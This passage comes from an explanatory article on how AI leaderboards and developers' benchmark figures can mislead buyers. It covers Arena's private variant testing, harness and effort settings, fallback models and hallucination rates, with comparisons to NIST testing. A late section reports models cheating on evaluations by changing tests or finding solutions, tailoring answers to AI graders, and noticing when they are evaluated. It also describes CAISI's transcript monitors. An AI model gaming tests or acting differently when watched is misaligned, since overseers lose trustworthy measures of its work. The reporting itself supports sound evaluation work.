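Real variants differ in quality, so the best score reflects some real quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this case and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The first gain requires a spread of about 65 points in the true ratings and the second a spread of about 27, so the result depends mostly on the assumed spread. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how far apart the 27 variants were.

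### What Arena answered

Arena made the same objection to the simulation, calling the spread arbitrary. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The table above gives 14 points for that case, and counting ties would lower that slightly, so Arena's figure looks right for variants of equal quality.

It also argues that any larger boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. That holds only if the developer releases the winning model, which Meta didn't do, and if the qualities that win votes are the ones the buyer needs.

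Arena replied that the identical models' two scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is ordinary noise. Singh and colleagues would agree, since a developer that picks the better of two scores takes advantage of that noise. Arena also complained that the researchers had left out the intervals, but the published paper includes them.

The dispute over open models' share of Arena's data is mostly about what counts as open. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of its data, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, at about 9%, separately from models that only have downloadable weights. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

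Arena is right that ArenaHard is a separate test from the leaderboard. It has 500 prompts, and another language model judges the answers, so the 112% gain doesn't directly measure human votes. Singh and colleagues had already reported that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. This makes the effect plausible on the leaderboard, but nobody has measured it there.

Whether the large companies got special treatment is still in dispute. Arena says it published its policy on unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and that any developer may enter as many variants as its capacity allows. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, but some of Cohere's entries were part of the experiment. Arena promised to state explicitly in a later version of the policy that everyone may test several variants, which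 suggests that developers could have missed this before. When Singh and colleagues presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS in 2025, they still called the testing undisclosed in the abstract, though they no longer named Meta there.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. Arena has done neither, saying that it only publishes results for models the public can use. A table full of codenames would not help anyone choose a product, but Arena could still print the number of variants tested beside the released model's score, so that readers could allow for the selection effect.

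### Arena in late 2026

Arena is now a company, and some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. It sells model developers and other companies detailed analysis drawn from its users, and by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $100 million. Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, Reuters reported, and another $200 million that October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

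Arena has had industry money from the start. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), its founding paper, lists Google and Microsoft among the supporters. This doesn't show that anybody can buy a higher rank. Arena publishes its ranking code and a portion of the votes, which outsiders can use to check the public scores, but they can't check the scores of variants that developers withdrew.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow developers to test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", with no fixed limit. Arena shares the results privately with the developer, who can withdraw a variant at any point. The developer can't stop a test of a model that is already public, and Arena publishes the score. At least a fifth of comparisons must be between two public models, so up to four in five can include an unreleased one.

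Some of the criticism led to changes. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. In July 2025 it also improved how it weights votes, so that models it shows more often don't distort the ratings. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena had set the number at 2,000 in its reply to Singh and colleagues, but its rules no longer give one. The April 2026 version of the rules also let a developer choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) for its public model, but the newer version leaves that line out.

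NIST lets a developer submit one face recognition entry every four months, so 27 entries would take nine years. Readers could see all 27 results, because NIST publishes every completed test. NIST also keeps its photographs secret, whereas Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help improve those models. NIST can be stricter partly because it only aims to measure, while Arena also lets developers try out unfinished models on the public. Language models also change too fast for a four-month wait. A buyer can assume that a NIST result is one of a few attempts, but has to guess how many attempts a developer made before getting an Arena score.

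The leading developers are still on the leaderboard. Arena added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra to its text ranking in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published that month, describes the ranking as a widely cited measure of quality. But "first on Arena" could now refer to any of more than a dozen tables, for text, search, documents, web development, images, video and other uses. The table for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, uses signals such as retries and file downloads as well as votes. Arena redefined two of those signals in autumn 2026, which changed many models' scores even though the models were the same.

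The same model can also appear at different settings on different leaderboards. In September and October 2026, Arena listed Claude Opus 5.5 at its "max" setting for web development, "high" for text and "medium" for search. The setting controls how much computing the model uses for an answer and affects the price. A company that runs the model at a cheaper setting than the one Arena ranked is using something different from what was tested, much as developers who downloaded Maverick were.

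## Frontier model benchmark claims and results in use

Arena ranks models by people's votes, but the figures a developer publishes when it launches a model come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. The developer runs its own model on these benchmarks and decides how, whereas NIST runs every face recognition algorithm itself under one set of rules. Because the developer's figures look much like NIST's error rates, a buyer can easily read them the same way.

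OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a 40-row benchmark table comparing the model with five others. In 13 rows, OpenAI gives no score for any competitor. OpenAI discloses many of the choices behind the figures in footnotes, and other testers have measured how much some of those choices affect the results.

### The software around the model

To play a game or fix a program, a language model needs a harness, software that passes it the task, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. The most striking result in OpenAI's table, on ARC-AGI-3, depends on the harness. Astra scored 99.9% on this set of unfamiliar puzzle games, which come without instructions, and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%.

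The two models ran in different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had criticized the official one. After each move, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

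ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra both ways at every setting for reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, with the cost of each run shown here to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's settings | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
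| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With OpenAI's settings and no reasoning, the model scored higher and cost less than it did in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. Effort made a large difference in the standard harness, but more effort did not always raise the score, since the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

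The score comparable to Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, still a large improvement. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it gives every company's model the same plain interface. OpenAI answers that its own settings are the ones used in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so they show what customers get. Both are right, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to a company that uses ChatGPT. It may not apply to a company that has written its own software around the model if that software discards the model's reasoning between steps. OpenAI advises developers to switch to its newer programming interface and turn on the settings it uses.

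### Effort, attempts and limits

OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort", so two rows of the table may describe the model at different settings and different prices. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models independently, publishes results for each setting. On the October version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one number, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low.

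The spread is wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index in October, it reported that Opus 5.5 led with 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 per task, and scored 35 at low effort, at $0.98. The low-effort score was one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. A buyer who picks Opus 5.5 because it ranks first, then runs it at low effort to save money, could get 20 more points from Sol for an extra 29 cents per task.

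The number of attempts also changes a score. SRE-Bench asks models to work out how a finished program works without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, four of them would have solved

1 − (1 − 0.559)^4 ≈ 96%

of the tasks. The actual figure is far lower because Sol mostly failed the same tasks each time. Asking again therefore helps less than the formula suggests, and it helps only a buyer who can tell which of the four answers is right. Artificial Analysis generally counts the first attempt.

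Limits on time or length can also lower a score. Sol scored 5.5% on a test OpenAI built from 20 recent vulnerabilities in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI calls that figure an artifact of a 300-turn cap, since Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The table still lists 5.5%, beside Astra's 39.0%. On another security test, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for both of its models, but says this made little difference.

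Even a short instruction is part of the configuration being tested. FrontierCode measures whether a model's changes to real software projects are good enough for the project to accept. OpenAI ran Astra on it with a message telling the model to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". The company says it didn't tune the message for the test and that a similar one is part of Codex. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, against 53.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Astra led in only three of the six rows of coding results.

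### Which model sat the test

The table's Claude Fable columns contain scores from more than one system. Anthropic's safeguards make Fable refuse many questions about biology and security. For one medical benchmark, OpenAI used answers from Claude Opus 5 wherever Fable 5.1 refused. For two others it took scores from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. It left Fable out of three life science tests because Fable refused most of the questions.

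Independent testers had run into this problem with the earlier Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so even professionals couldn't easily tell which model had answered. Testers have since started to label such results, and Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 as "max with fallback". When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it noted that Fable 5.2's results on one test of office work excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

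Falling back to a weaker model during a test isn't a flaw in the test for a buyer if the product does the same thing. A hospital that asks Fable about infectious diseases will also get refusals or a weaker model's answers. The Mythos scores are more misleading, because ordinary Fable customers don't get Mythos.

OpenAI's own security scores have the same weakness. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the version tested lacked the product's safeguards. At launch, the public version refused to write such attacks, so a security team that bought Astra in September because of that score could not have used it for this work. OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for defenders.

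### What an overall rank combines

Buyers who don't want to read 40 rows of results can use a composite score such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions and publishes its method. It says the index may not suit every use, but is confident that no other metric is more useful for comparing models.

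A model's index score and rank also depend on the version of the index. The launch table gave Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1, behind three Claude models, with Fable 5.1 leading on 65.7. Six days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put both models at 53, in joint first place. The second comparison used a different scale, which lowered both scores and changed the order.

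The top model on the index can change within days. Opus 5.5 led the new version on October 27. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, although Google was offering it only to selected users. By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 led and GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

No model led on everything. In October, Opus 5.5 had the best score on three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models shared the remaining six. Some of the leads are also small for the number of tasks behind them. Opus 5.5 solved 46% of the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, and the next three models solved 42%. If those tasks are a random sample of programming work, the standard error of one model's score is about

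√(0.46 × 0.54 / 132) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

so the lead is no bigger than the typical error that comes from the choice of tasks. Running each task three times, as Artificial Analysis does, reduces the luck in the model's attempts but not in that choice. Because every model gets the same tasks, the comparison between models is somewhat firmer than either score alone.

### How often a model guesses

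For a face search, the threshold decides whether the system returns a doubtful match or nothing. A language model makes a similar choice when it doesn't know a fact, since it can guess or say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions that models must answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, keeps accuracy separate from the hallucination rate:

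accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

The second denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). When the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declined to answer, so 59% is not the share of its answers that were wrong. The rate resembles the false positive identification rate, which counts only searches for people who aren't in the gallery. Both denominators include only cases where the best response is to return nothing.

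*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 50% for Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model. The table below turns these rates into counts for 1,000 questions. Carbon's accuracy was 58% and Argon's was 48%. Opus 5.5's accuracy is derived from its overall score of 48, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is an assumption, but it should be at least as high as Opus 5.5's because the model ranked second only to Fable 5.2.

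| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, if 65% accurate | 650 | 207 | 143 | 24% |

A buyer who checks every answer might choose Opus 5.5, which answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model. A benefits office that passes answers straight to the public would do better with Argon, even though it declines half the questions. All of these models would make fewer mistakes on everyday questions or when given the right documents, because the test questions are hard and the models had no search tools.

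The hallucination rate can also mislead on its own. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 25 of the other 50, a rate of 50%. A second model answers 80 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20. Its rate is higher, at 60%, but it gives about half as many wrong answers.

The overall index barely reflects these differences. Avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5% of the index, so the gap of 48 percentage points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Carbon accounts for 2.4 index points. Astra scored 62 and Carbon 60. Doubling the weight to 10%, and shrinking the other weights to match, would give about 61 for Astra and 61.5 for Carbon, so a small change in the weights could have tied them or reversed their order. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September, although one guessed about 4% of the time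 when it didn't know the answer and the other about half the time.

NIST avoids this problem by holding the false positive rate constant and comparing misses. Artificial Analysis lets each model guess without limit and subtracts a penalty for wrong guesses. It can't easily use NIST's method because developers don't give testers a threshold to adjust. A buyer can tell the model to admit when it is unsure, but benchmark tables don't show how much that instruction would lower the rate.

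### From passing a test to doing the work

For several years, the standard test of AI models' programming skill was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix, which automated tests check.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked in March 2026 whether the projects would accept such fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes that AI systems had written from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also had them review human fixes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and METR's estimate of one half is adjusted for this. The comparison is harsh on the AI systems in one respect, because they had one try,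 while a human programmer can revise a fix after a reviewer's comments.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for two other reasons. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests, many of which rejected correct fixes. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory, which suggests they had seen them in training. NIST avoids the second problem by keeping its photographs secret. Language model testers have begun to do the same, and private questions or answers now make up 60% of the Intelligence Index.

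FrontierCode 2.0 is one of those private tests, and it is meant to measure what METR's reviewers judged: whether a maintainer would accept a change. A change scores zero if it fails any essential check. The best score in October 2026 was 46%, which leaves more than half of the tasks undone. Automated tests and another language model do the judging, however, so the score is still a proxy for a person's decision.

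In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. A company that judges a pilot by asking its staff whether the tool helped could make the same mistake.

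Those tools are now old, and METR's attempt to repeat the trial shows how hard it has become to measure AI's effect on developers' speed. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but the margin of error for each group included a slowdown. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial left out some of the work where AI helps most. The models of autumn 2026 are far stronger than those in either trial, so the 2025 slowdown is weak evidence of how they affect developers' speed.

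People's experience of a new model can still differ from its scores. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers complained of pointless loops, confusing replies and tasks that the models declared finished too soon. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, reviewers writing about "GPT-6.2" in the same week may not have used the same software. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered mostly negative reactions ten days after the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

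### Models that cheat on the test

A model that acts on a computer can get a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the published solution or changing the tests so that they pass. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looks for this in transcripts, which record everything a model wrote and did during an evaluation.

There are too many transcripts for people to read, so CAISI (2025) uses three other language models as reviewers. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. It looks for cheating and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case as cheating if the average rating is at least 5. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest runs but miss more cheating. The reviewers also flag whether the cheating led directly to the successful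 result, so readers can tell whether it inflated the score.

A model can also follow a test's rules and still tailor its answers to the grader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This matters for the Intelligence Index because language models judge several of its benchmarks. For the largest test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce any advantage a model might get from a judge of its own family, but this wouldn't help against a style that all the judges like.

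Unlike face recognition software, an AI model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that a model it examined before release often considered that it might be under evaluation. A few days after launch, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

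### What buyers make of the scores

Amelia Hardy and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy for a 2024 study called *More than Marketing?* Most used benchmarks as a sign of which model was better. Academics were fairly content with them as a measure of progress. People who had to choose a model for a product, or make policy, often found benchmarks inadequate for the decision, sometimes including ones their own organisation had built. They complained that tests had unclear goals and didn't reflect real use. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are, and the models have changed completely since then, but a police force could make the same complaint about a ranking based on border photographs.

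Governments tell their departments to do their own testing. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to test high-impact AI, such as systems that help decide people's benefits, before using it, with tests that reflect expected real-world results. An agency that can't inspect the model can send it queries and judge the answers. A companion memo on buying AI calls for contracts that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. In its February 2025 AI Playbook, the UK government tells departments to manage AI systems throughout their life and to keep monitoring them for drift, bias and hallucinations after they go live.

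This advice is easier to follow for a language model than for face recognition. Essex Police needed university researchers and 188 actors to find out how many people its cameras missed. A law firm can send two models 100 old contracts whose problems its lawyers already know and count the errors in an afternoon. A gap of less than about 14 points between the models' scores could be chance if each finds the problem about half the time, although using the same contracts for both narrows that margin.

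The trial has to use the same setup the firm will use, since changing the harness alone moved Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. It should also include some questions that the documents can't answer, to show how often the model guesses.

What the firm learns applies mostly to contracts. A face recognition system does one job, so its error rate is informative when the threshold, gallery and picture quality are stated. A language model may draft letters, check spreadsheets and answer questions about pensions, and its error rate differs for each task, so neither NIST nor anyone else can give a single error rate for the model.

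The result also goes out of date quickly. A police force can keep one version of its face recognition software for years, but GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship within eleven weeks. A newer version can also be worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it left out key facts more often. A company using the model to explain its code to new staff would have got worse answers after upgrading, despite the higher index score.
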